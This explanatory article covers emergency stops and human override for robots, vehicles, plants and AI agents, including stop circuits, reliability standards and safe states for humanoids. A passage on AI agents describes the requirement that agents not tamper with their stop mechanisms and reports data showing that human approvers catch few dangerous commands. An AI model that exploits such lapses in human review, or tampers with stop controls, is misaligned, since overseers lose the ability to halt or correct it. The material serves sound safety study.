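# Emergency stops and human override for autonomous robots and AI systems

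## What it means for a human to be able to intervene

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless cars and warehouse robots work this way, and so do programs that write code or move files for an hour at a time. Human override is any human action that replaces or cancels what such a system would have done. The emergency stop, usually a red button, is its best-known form. Lawmakers have begun to require some form of override. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez points out that the phrase does not specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or what counts as a safe result.

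### Kinds of override

A mobile robot can drive into a worker much as a vehicle can, a hazard that OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists in its technical manual. For example, a robot might be carrying a pallet down a warehouse aisle when a worker steps out from between two racks with her back to it.

A protective stop is one that a safety device triggers automatically. For example, a laser scanner sweeps a zone of floor in front of a robot, and the robot halts when the scanner detects an object there. According to *Types of stop*, a manual page for MiR's mobile robots, the robot resumes two seconds after the object has left the zone. A protective stop does not count as an override because no human has acted.

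If a colleague instead sees the robot coming and hits the nearest red button, that is an emergency stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for this function, defines it by the single human action that starts it. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving. Engineers sort stops into categories by whether and when they remove power. On a MiR robot, the button cuts power to every moving part. To restart the robot, somebody has to release the button and then press a separate restart button.

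With more time, the colleague has gentler options. She can pause the robot from its control panel, which leaves the moving parts connected to their power supply. She can correct it while it keeps working, for instance by sending it down the next aisle or slowing it near the racks. Or she can take over and steer it herself until the worker is clear. A takeover is harder to design for than the other options. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, says it requires a defined control transition and a bounded handover delay. Without them, the person and the robot may both steer for a second or two, or neither may.

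Standard-setters and regulators want warehouses to rely first on guards, scanners and layouts that keep people and robots apart, and only then on the emergency stop. ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards. OSHA advises against using complementary measures as the main protection for any hazard of medium initial risk or above. In the aisle, the scanner should have stopped the robot before the colleague needed to do anything.

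### Why people avoid the red button

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as an unplanned human change to an automated process that lasts only for a time or for a single case. The automation stays active in the background, and either the person or the system can resume it at once. An emergency stop is easy to trigger but harder to recover from, because it shuts the process down and requires a restart. Herrmann argues that because a restart can be slow and expensive, people tend to avoid the button and let the process run, or they find an unofficial workaround.

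Manufacturers give their customers further reasons to hesitate before pressing an emergency stop. MiR warns that a button pressed too many times may fail when someone needs it. An industrial-robot manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *What is an emergency stop?* tells operators not to use the function for ordinary stops because it causes wear on the robot. Both warnings make sense mechanically, but staff also learn from them that pressing the button is a serious act.

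This conflicts somewhat with ISO's requirement that the design let people decide to press the stop without first considering the effects. A designer can largely meet that requirement for physical effects by making sure the stop creates no new danger. The lost half-hour of production is harder to prevent by design, and it is the kind of effect Herrmann expects people to weigh.

Herrmann's main example is the brake assistant in trucks. When a car joining the highway cuts in close, the assistant can brake when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off, and sometimes they forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset period, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so.

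Herrmann develops six levels of intervention from cases like this, ordered by how much planning they demand. With a self-parking car, the first level is halting it while a group of children passes. At the second, the driver takes the wheel. At the third, she changes a threshold so that the car turns earlier and avoids a tree bed. The higher levels cover changes made as experiments, changes that take effect over a future period, and changes to several connected processes at once. In the warehouse, a pause is at the first level and a takeover at the second. A correction may be at the second level if the person gives a short command, or at the third if the person alters a setting.

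The scheme does not cover permanent changes. Herrmann illustrates the distinction with an office coffee machine, where turning a knob for more water affects one cup and the next drinker gets the usual settings. If nearly everyone turns the knob, somebody should change the preset.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, without experiments, and says that no complete intervention interface exists yet, only isolated features such as the party mode on a heating system. Lab studies are also difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers cannot stage on demand. The claim that people shy away from emergency stops is plausible, but Herrmann does not measure how often this happens. Quick resumption helps only once the hazard has gone. A timer that restarts the robot while the worker is still lying in the aisle would cause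 the outcome that ISO's manual reset is meant to prevent. The proposal is best read as an addition to the red button that is easy to use when a person is merely uneasy.

### The intervention chain

Whichever action the colleague picks, it protects the worker only if several steps all succeed. Somebody has to notice the trouble and decide to act. The command has to reach the machine, and the machine has to carry it out in time. The machine must also end up in a safe state, because a robot that halts on command can still injure someone if it halts on top of their foot.

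To notice a problem, a person needs both an available cue and the ability to detect it, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats as separate conditions. If a rack hides a worker, even an alert colleague won't see them. People also differ in when they decide to intervene. In the experiment reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot waited for plain signs such as the robot standing still, whereas experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when it navigated inefficiently. One of the experts thought afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer also needs self-control, the intention to do the job properly, access to the relevant facts, and the power to change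 the outcome.

The table's numbers for the emergency stop in the aisle are illustrative, not measured. Each is the probability that a link holds, given that all the links above it have held.

| Link | In the warehouse | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The colleague sees the robot and the worker | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Decide | She chooses to press the button | 0.95 | 0.855 |
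| Command arrives | The signal reaches the robot's safety controller | 0.999 | 0.854 |
| System obeys | Motors and brakes carry out the stop | 0.99 | 0.846 |
| In time | The robot halts before it reaches the worker | 0.90 | 0.761 |
| Safe state | The halted robot and its load hurt nobody | 0.98 | 0.746 |

The intervention works about three times in four, even though the button and its wiring fail only once in a thousand times. A flawless button would raise the probability of success from 0.746 to 0.747, and a robot that always obeyed would raise it further to 0.754. Raising noticing and timing from 0.90 to 0.99 each would instead bring it to about 0.90. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, so it can never exceed the smallest of them, and spending money on the most reliable step improves it very little.

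The same arithmetic applies to long software tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a program that gets each step right 95 percent of the time but completes twenty steps in a row only about 36 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. The probabilities in the warehouse table are conditional, so they don't require this assumption, but they are harder to estimate. A colleague who notices late also presses late, so the 0.90 for timing averages cases of early and late noticing.

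A death on an escalator near Boston shows that an emergency stop can fail because nobody presses it. Perez reports that early on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. At least some noticed him, since two pulled at him briefly before moving on. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that on July 31 a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station. This time the person just ahead of her pressed the button, and she came away with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Riders had access to a stop button on both days, but two cases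 are too few to show how often bystanders use one, and the second followed press coverage of the first.

### What "guaranteed" can mean

Engineers can give a failure rate for a stop under stated conditions, but they can't promise that it will always work. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page from a robot-arm maker's manual, puts the probability of a dangerous failure of its emergency stop at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That averages about one failure every 4,000 years for one robot running continuously, or one every four years across a thousand robots. If a fault can stay hidden until a yearly test, the chance that the function is not working at any given moment averages roughly one in 8,000, well below the one in 1,000 implied by the table's 0.999.

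The failure rate applies only to a robot that someone has installed and maintained as specified, and MiR's warning about worn-out buttons shows how a user can stop meeting those conditions without knowing it. The rate also covers only failures after someone presses the button. Doosan Robotics gives its protective stop a rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about six times the rate for its emergency stop. An automatic stop may well still protect the worker in the aisle better, provided that the scanner detects her, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger and deciding to act.

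Can the human links carry a number too? *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for software that defends computer networks on its own, defines an intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[a qualified override arrives within the time limit | system state s, time t]

An auditor can check the claim that a human oversees the system by estimating whether staff could intervene. The estimate uses logs of how quickly staff acknowledge alarms, the availability of the override channel, and confirmation that someone was on call. It may overstate the staff's ability to respond if most of the logged alarms were routine and a real emergency is unfamiliar.

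### Learned behavior, agents and the two jobs a person can have

So far the robot could have been following instructions that an engineer wrote line by line. Many newer systems follow a learned policy. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation: given these scanner readings, slow down; given those, turn left. Training is the process that produces such a rule from examples or trial runs, by adjusting a great many numbers inside a program until its choices score well. The result is seldom a rule that anyone can read, so a supervisor cannot look up what the robot will do in an aisle unlike those it trained on. (Stopping a system while it is still learning raises a separate problem, safe interruptibility: whether the stops distort the policy it ends up with.)

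A learning system can also help people notice when to intervene. *Physical AI* describes a method called ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot carries several versions of its policy and calls a human when they disagree, a sign that the situation is new, or when it estimates that the task is likely to fail. In a test, ten people played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that fitted pegs into holes. Both the robots and the people did better at their tasks than with the next-best methods, and the people had to intervene fewer times. But the robot estimated only the risk of failing at the task, not the risk of injuring a bystander.

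An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing. It might search the web, edit files and run commands, with each step depending on the last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. This is more than an emergency stop button offers, since a button can halt actions but not reverse them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

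A person overseeing an agent can have one of two roles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels: a human in the loop approves each decision, and a human on the loop monitors the system, which acts on its own unless the person intervenes on an exception. Waiting for approval nearly removes the timing link from the chain, but it tests the noticing link dozens or hundreds of times a day.

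People become less likely to notice and refuse a dangerous action as they review more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. In a controlled study, the company had a vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the requests shown to each of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6 percent of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers might have taken more care with projects of their own. Still, if people notice the danger and decide to intervene only 13.6 percent of the time, the later steps of an intervention cannot raise its overall success rate above that. Claude Code users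 reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve, though rejecting a plan one dislikes is easier than spotting a destructive command.

Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when something looks unusual. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions that found this pattern. These users handle fewer routine requests, but they again have to react in time, because the agent keeps working while they decide whether to intervene.

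## How an emergency stop halts a machine

Pressing the red button interrupts an electric current that the robot needs to keep moving, so no program has to receive a message or act on it. Most design rules for emergency stops build on this arrangement, which also explains why a microphone or camera is a poor replacement for the button.

### From the button to the brake

The emergency stop button contains two electrical contacts that are normally closed, meaning they conduct until someone presses the button. Each contact carries current around its own circuit, or channel, to a safety relay, a device that cuts off the motors when the current stops. In a simple relay, the current from each channel flows through a coil, whose magnetism holds an output contact closed against a spring. Pressing the button stops the current, so both coils lose their magnetism and the springs pull the output contacts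 open. The output contacts are wired in series, so either one can cut off the motors alone.

A snapped wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply also interrupts the current and stops the robot. The warehouse loses some working time, but staff learn of the fault at once. If the button had to switch a current on instead, a broken wire could go unnoticed until somebody needed the stop.

A fault that keeps the current flowing after someone presses the button is harder to detect. Two crushed wires can touch, or relay contacts can weld together after many cycles. The second channel still stops the robot. The safety relay also checks that both channels and both outputs have opened, and it blocks a restart if one has not. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes relays that signal their position reliably because a rigid link joins the power contact to a signalling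 contact, so the two can never be closed together. Larger sites often replace the relay with a safety controller, a programmable device that handles many buttons, doors and scanners.

The interruption then reaches the drive, the electronics that feed the motor. A typical modern drive switches power transistors on and off in a complicated pattern of pulses, creating the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. A microprocessor computes the pattern and sends it through optocouplers, which pass signals across an insulating gap as light. In an example circuit from DGUV, opening a guard door releases a relay and cuts the optocouplers' supply voltage. An emergency-stop button can break the same circuit. The microprocessor may keep sending pulses, but they no longer reach the transistors.

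Many machines also have a brake that engages when it loses power. Springs push the brake's lining toward a disc, and electricity holds the lining away while the machine runs.

The emergency stop's signal path has to work without the main software because people may need to stop the machine when that software crashes. A frozen program may keep the last motion command active and ignore all new input. If a stop runs on a single channel through the drive's microprocessor, DGUV gives it a reliability grade of b at most, on a scale from a (lowest) to e, and notes that most machines need a higher grade.

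Safety controllers run their own software. *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), university course notes, explains that designers who combine safety functions and ordinary control in one system must show that the ordinary functions cannot block or delay the safety functions, even after a failure. Manufacturers achieve this separation with, for example, certified safety cores or a second processor.

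### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The examples come from Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024).

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | A fire at the machine | Yes |
| 1 | On while the machine brakes, then off | A guided vehicle that meets an obstacle | Yes |
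| 2 | On during the stop and afterwards | A pause before an operator moves the machine by small steps | No |

Category 1 often stops a heavy machine sooner than category 0 does, because a powered motor can brake the machine instead of letting it coast. It can also avoid creating a new hazard, as in Control Design's example of a cold rolling mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension. A controlled stop lets the drive lower the tension gradually, while a sudden loss of power would leave the sheet taut and liable to break. Category 2 cannot serve as an emergency stop because the motors stay powered after stopping, and a later fault could restart them.

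A category 1 stop depends on the drive braking the motor successfully. DGUV distinguishes drives that monitor the braking from drives that only wait a fixed time before cutting the power. On a drive that only waits, the braking can fail unnoticed, and in the worst case the motor speeds up until the time runs out. DGUV considers monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum can weigh tons and may break loose if it is out of balance. If the braking fails, even a monitored drive can only cut the power and let the motor coast, so the designer has to allow for the longer stopping distance.

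### Safe torque off

Drives carry out a category 0 stop, and the last step of a category 1 stop, through a function called safe torque off, which ensures that the motor receives no power that could produce torque (turning force). *Definitions*, from a Schneider Electric drive manual, describes the function's purpose as preventing an unintended start, not stopping a motor that is already turning.

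A motor without torque cannot hold anything up. Suppose the warehouse robot has a lift and has raised its pallet. If the motor alone was holding the pallet against gravity, safe torque off lets the pallet sink or drop. Every emergency stop ends with the motor power off, so DGUV calls mechanical brakes indispensable on vertical axes. (A walking humanoid has the same problem with its own weight.)

The brake then becomes part of the safety function, and the site has to test it. DGUV recommends that the motor push against the closed brake with 1.5 times the maximum load torque to check that the load stays in place. At least once a year, the site should also let the brake stop a moving load and measure how far the load travels. A brake with a hardened lining can pass the static test and still take too long to stop a moving load.

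Safe torque off also has more minor limitations. Voltage can remain at the motor terminals, so an electrician needs a separate isolating switch. Faults in the power electronics can make a stationary motor jerk. This movement hardly matters on a conveyor, but it can injure the fingers of someone clamping a tool into a milling machine by hand.

### How the stop has to behave

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires an emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. However, the stop must not interfere with other protective measures, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Some equipment may therefore have to stay on. For example, if a magnet is holding a spinning workpiece, cutting the magnet's power could throw the workpiece.

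Once someone presses the button, it latches, meaning it stays engaged by itself. No start command may then affect the stopped machinery. If the warehouse's dispatch software sends the robot a new order while the colleague is helping the worker up, the robot must stay where it is. The manual reset permits a restart but does not start the machine, and ISO also says the operating instructions should call for inspecting the machine beforehand.

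The part of the machinery that an emergency stop button stops is its span of control. ISO's default is the whole machine. Designers may choose a smaller span if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, and a span may also cover a group of machines. Spans can overlap, but anyone at a button must be able to tell which machinery it stops. A warehouse might have a button on each robot and others on the walls that stop only the conveyor. If a robot is about to hit a worker and a colleague presses a wall button, thinking it stops the robot, the worker may be hit even though every component works correctly.

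ISO's rule against using an emergency stop as a substitute for other protection makes sense partly because a person has to trigger the stop. The rule also protects people who work inside machines. ISO states that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. If a technician presses the button and climbs in to clear a jam, someone else could reset it and restart the machine. A lockable power isolator guards against this.

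### How reliable the circuit has to be

Standards express the reliability of a safety function as a limit on its rate of dangerous failures, those that would leave the machine running when it should stop. ISO 13849 sorts these rates into performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 into safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Lundteigen shows how the two scales correspond. The last column of the table converts the highest permitted rate into years of continuous operation.

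| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | At the highest rate, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Judged by rate alone, the Doosan arm's emergency stop, at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is in the range for level e, and its protective stop is in the range for level d. A level applies to the whole function, from the button or sensor to the motor, and also sets requirements for the circuit's structure.

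Lundteigen shows how designers lower the dangerous failure rate, with the example of a circular saw that must stop when someone opens its door. A contactor, a heavy-duty relay, disconnects the motor. If workers open the door once a minute for sixteen hours a day, the contactor operates 350,400 times a year, and wear gives it a dangerous failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If automatic tests detect 75 percent of these failures and stop the machine each time, only the undetected quarter remains dangerous, and the rate falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

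The designer can then add a second contactor, so that the saw keeps running only if both fail. Some causes can disable both at once, such as overheating in a shared cabinet or a defect in a batch of parts. If β is the share of failures that have a common cause, λ the undetected failure rate of one contactor and T the time between inspections, the rate for the pair is:

(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

With β at 10 percent and T at one year, or 8,760 hours, the first term is about 0.18 × 10⁻⁸ and the second is 5 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 5.18 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly a tenth of the rate for one tested contactor. If the two contactors failed independently, the rate would be about 0.22 × 10⁻⁸, more than twenty times lower. Common-cause failures account for about 97 percent of the total, so a third identical contactor would help very little. Using a different type of contactor, or housing the two separately, would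 probably help more.

The door sensor in Lundteigen's example adds 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, bringing the total for the sensor and contactors to 1.32 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That total is in the range for level d, even though the pair of contactors alone is in the range for level e.

An emergency-stop button may go unused for months, which reduces wear but lets faults stay hidden longer. Redundancy can hide faults too, because if one channel fails, the other still stops the machine and nobody notices unless the relay is monitoring both. The calculation also leaves out design mistakes, such as a wiring plan that connects a button to the wrong machine. Lundteigen suggests that IEC 62061 has no SIL 4 probably because people interact with machines so much that human error would make such a low failure rate very hard to achieve.

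### The 2025 robot standard and the EU regulation

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, every robot application must have an emergency stop, with a default reliability of PL c or SIL 1. Protective stops have a stricter default of PL d or SIL 2, which fits the emergency stop's role as a backup. The 2011 edition required PL d and a fault-tolerant circuit structure for all safety functions. Designers may now depart from the defaults if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment.

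The new edition also requires a normal stop for routine uses such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions reports that one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Staff could then keep the red button for emergencies, which could ease the problem that manufacturers' warnings about worn-out buttons create.

The standard would not fully cover the robot in the warehouse aisle. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), in the part on complete robot applications, covers warehouses but excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform or driverless truck. It also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

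Since September 7, 2026, the EU has presumed that robots built to the new edition meet the Machinery Directive requirements that the standard covers. On January 20, 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces that directive. Its emergency-stop clause requires at least one stop device on machinery, except on portable hand-held or hand-guided machines and where a stop device would not reduce the risk. The controls must be easy to identify, see and reach. They must work in every operating mode and stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The clause also repeats ISO's rules on latching, restarting and the stop's role as a backup.

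Other clauses in the regulation apply to machines that learn. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. The manufacturer must also prevent changes to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes itself while learning.

### Voice, gestures and AI perception

People could stop a robot without a button if it recognized speech or gestures. The colleague in the aisle may be twenty meters from the nearest button, and a worker pinned against a rack may not have a free hand. Shouting also comes naturally, even without training. In the illustrative warehouse calculation, the robot halted in time in 90 percent of the cases where the earlier steps had succeeded. If a shout stopped the robot in time in half of the remaining cases, the overall probability of success would rise from 0.746 to 0.787,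 a much larger gain than a flawless button would bring.

Under current rules, a voice command is unlikely to qualify as the required emergency stop. ISO defines an emergency stop device as one that a person operates manually. The European Union's regulation calls for some learning machines to respond appropriately to words, gestures and facial expressions, but this requirement falls under ergonomics, not the emergency-stop clause.

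The separation makes engineering sense because a lost signal in a button circuit stops the machine. A microphone normally picks up no command, so a missed shout looks the same as no shout. A watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop when an expected signal fails to arrive, can detect a dead microphone or a crashed program, but not a speech recognizer that is running normally and misses a shout over the noise of a forklift.

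A recognizer that misses one shout in a hundred may be at least as reliable as a button. If a button's circuit is at the weakest end of PL c and its faults stay hidden until a yearly test, it would be out of action about 1.3 percent of the time on average. But a technician can find such a fault by pressing the button. The recognizer would probably miss shouts more often when it is noisy or people are panicking, so a test in a quiet hall could easily overlook those misses.

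A stop command sent through the robot's learned controller may also fail because the controller itself has gone wrong. If the same camera and neural network steer the robot and recognize a raised hand, a dirty lens can disable both functions. The share of failures with a common cause could then be far higher than the 10 percent in Lundteigen's example. Retraining might also change how the controller responds to the command, and nobody could check by reading the new policy.

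One weakness of an independent circuit is that it cuts the power regardless of what the robot is doing. A category 1 stop is a compromise in which the ordinary controller slows the robot and lowers its load, while the independent circuit monitors the braking and cuts the power if the robot does not slow as expected.

Designers can add voice and gesture stops, but the recognizer should only be able to trigger a stop, never release one or delay the button. A missed shout then leaves people no worse off, as long as the buttons stay within reach and people don't waste time shouting when they could press one. False alarms are a bigger worry, because a latched stop after every overheard "stop" would tempt staff to disconnect the microphone. A category 2 pause would make false alarms less disruptive. A camera system that halts the robot when it detects a person would be a protective stop, and it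 could work alongside the laser scanner under the same restrictions.

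## When stopping is itself dangerous

Whether a stop is safe depends on the machine and on what it is doing when the command arrives. Cutting the power usually makes a warehouse robot safer, because its wheels and brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot would fall over, possibly onto a nearby worker.

### What makes a state safe

A system is in a safe state if people can leave it there without it causing further harm. "Stopped" only describes its speed. To check whether a state qualifies, an engineer needs to know how long it has to last and what has to keep working in the meantime. One way to write this down is:

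Pr(harm within time T | state s, supports R keep working) ≤ ε

The supports R are whatever maintains the state, such as a brake, a battery or a supply of compressed air. The limit ε is the highest risk the designer accepts. A car stopped in a fast lane might stay within the limit for ten seconds but not for ten minutes.

Shutting down a locomotive contributed to the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster. Perez recounts that on July 5, 2013, an engineer left a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply them. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. This was right for the fire, but it also cut off the air supply to the brakes,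 and the pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

### Robots that need power to stand

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. Industrial robots often stop by braking their joints, but *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, warns that a humanoid with braked joints becomes a standing pendulum and falls uncontrolled. A rigid robot 1.7 meters tall and leaning five degrees would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, by a simple calculation. If it weighs 68 kilograms, the fall releases roughly as much energy as dropping a 27-kilogram sack from two meters.

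Letting the joints go limp is no better. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares several ways for a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 meters tall, to fall. A passive collapse with zero motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. A category 0 stop, which removes power at once, would cause the same kind of collapse.

Designers have three main alternatives, each of which keeps the motors powered for some time after the command.

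| Response | Power | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | None | None | The robot falls uncontrolled |
| Controlled descent | Until the robot is on the floor | Control throughout the descent | The robot may hit someone on the way down |
| Braced posture, such as a wide kneel | Until the posture holds itself up | Balance control during the move | Needs time and floor space |
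| Powered standstill | As long as the robot stands | Continuous balance control | A flat battery or a later fault can end it |

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, tested a controlled fall on a G1. A small neural network reads the robot's balance and joint sensors fifty times a second and predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, a second policy, trained by trial and error in simulation to limit damage to the robot, takes over the motors. It often pulls in the legs so that the lower body lands first, or braces with the elbows and turns the hands away from the ground. Each prediction takes less than half a millisecond on board, and training the falling policy took a modest 280 hours of graphics-processor time.

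In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy lowered the average peak contact force by 68 percent compared with leaving the walking controller on, and by 59 percent compared with damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement. On the physical robot, the team measured the impulse of the impact, which combines force and duration, and found a peak 22 percent lower than in damping mode. This reduction is smaller than the 68 percent figure partly because the measure and the baseline differ.

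The predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06 percent of stable moments as falls. At fifty predictions a second, it would raise a false alarm about every half minute if the errors were evenly spread. The simulations included deliberate disturbances, so ordinary walking should produce fewer false alarms, and the team saw none when it gently pushed the real robot. If a person pressed a stop button, the robot wouldn't need a prediction and could begin its descent while still balanced. The experiments on the physical robot covered pushes, trips and missteps, but not commanded stops. The system is also reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground.

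A bigger gap is that the training protected the robot and not the people around it. The reward penalized contact with the head or hands at a weight of 1,000 and contact with the torso at 0.5, but it included no penalty for hitting a bystander. A robot that throws out an arm to save its cameras could injure the worker beside it. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people sacrifice their limbs to protect their heads, whereas any broken part can take a commercial robot out of service. Near people, a designer may have to accept that damage to avoid injuring someone.

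A controlled descent also loses some of the independence that makes an ordinary emergency stop dependable, because the software that balances the robot has to keep working during the stop. The usual backup, cutting the power, makes the robot fall. RPTU and its partners plan to build a safety computer certifiable to SIL 3 and PL e, the top levels in the machine standards, and to develop a procedure for certifying humanoids.

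For now, the simpler solution is to fence off the robot so that a site can cut the power without the robot falling on anyone. At a trade show in 2025, Agility Robotics had its humanoid, Digit, move containers inside a confined area. The company's chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said there that the industry lacked even a basic red-button stop for humanoids (Tech Briefs, 2025).

ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation, well short of publication. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls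 entirely. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications.

Robots could need fewer full stops if they responded better to danger earlier. Nathan Bivans, a US adviser on ISO's robot standards, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a humanoid should slow down, reroute or pause as the risk rises. Bivans is also chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems. Graded responses are sensible, but someone still has to decide what the robot does when a person presses the stop button.

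### Cars that move after they stop

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Stopping in the lane is quickest, but another driver may run into the car from behind. Pulling over reduces that risk but requires the car to move again, using sensors and software that may have contributed to the problem.

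On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over while she was pinned between the wheels. The taxi dragged her 20 feet (about six meters), and she suffered severe injuries.

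Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the root cause. Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

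Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact with another vehicle. It was dangerous here because the software could end the car's first stop without anyone looking underneath. An industrial emergency stop stays engaged until a person resets it. A car could similarly stay put after any collision until a person, on site or through cameras that show the area under the car, confirmed that it was clear. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump, but it should not depend on the software recognizing what the car has hit, which it failed to do in San Francisco.

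### Plants and trains

A chemical reactor can keep producing heat after its operators stop feeding it. If they cut all power, the cooling pumps stop too, and pressure may rise until the vessel leaks or bursts. A safer sequence might shut off the feed first, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then release the remaining pressure. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. US law allows for this even when a court halts work at a site that poses an imminent danger, because the shutdown has to be possible "in a safe and orderly manner".

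Engineers fix the shutdown sequence in advance and back it up with several layers of protection. An operator responds to alarms first. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, a safety instrumented system of sensors, logic and shutdown valves acts automatically. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. A loss of power or signal often drives the process toward a safe state too. For example, springs might close a fuel valve but open a cooling-water valve.

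Attackers can reprogram a shutdown sequence that runs in software, which they can't do to a hard-wired button. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut down the plant.

Passengers on a stopped train can add to the danger. On August 25, 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a London Underground train at Holland Park station. According to RAIB's official investigation report, *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), pulling the passenger alarm handle applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with an emergency more easily. At Holland Park, the train had moved about five meters when a passenger pulled the handle, so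 it stopped with its front car partly in the tunnel and all its doors locked.

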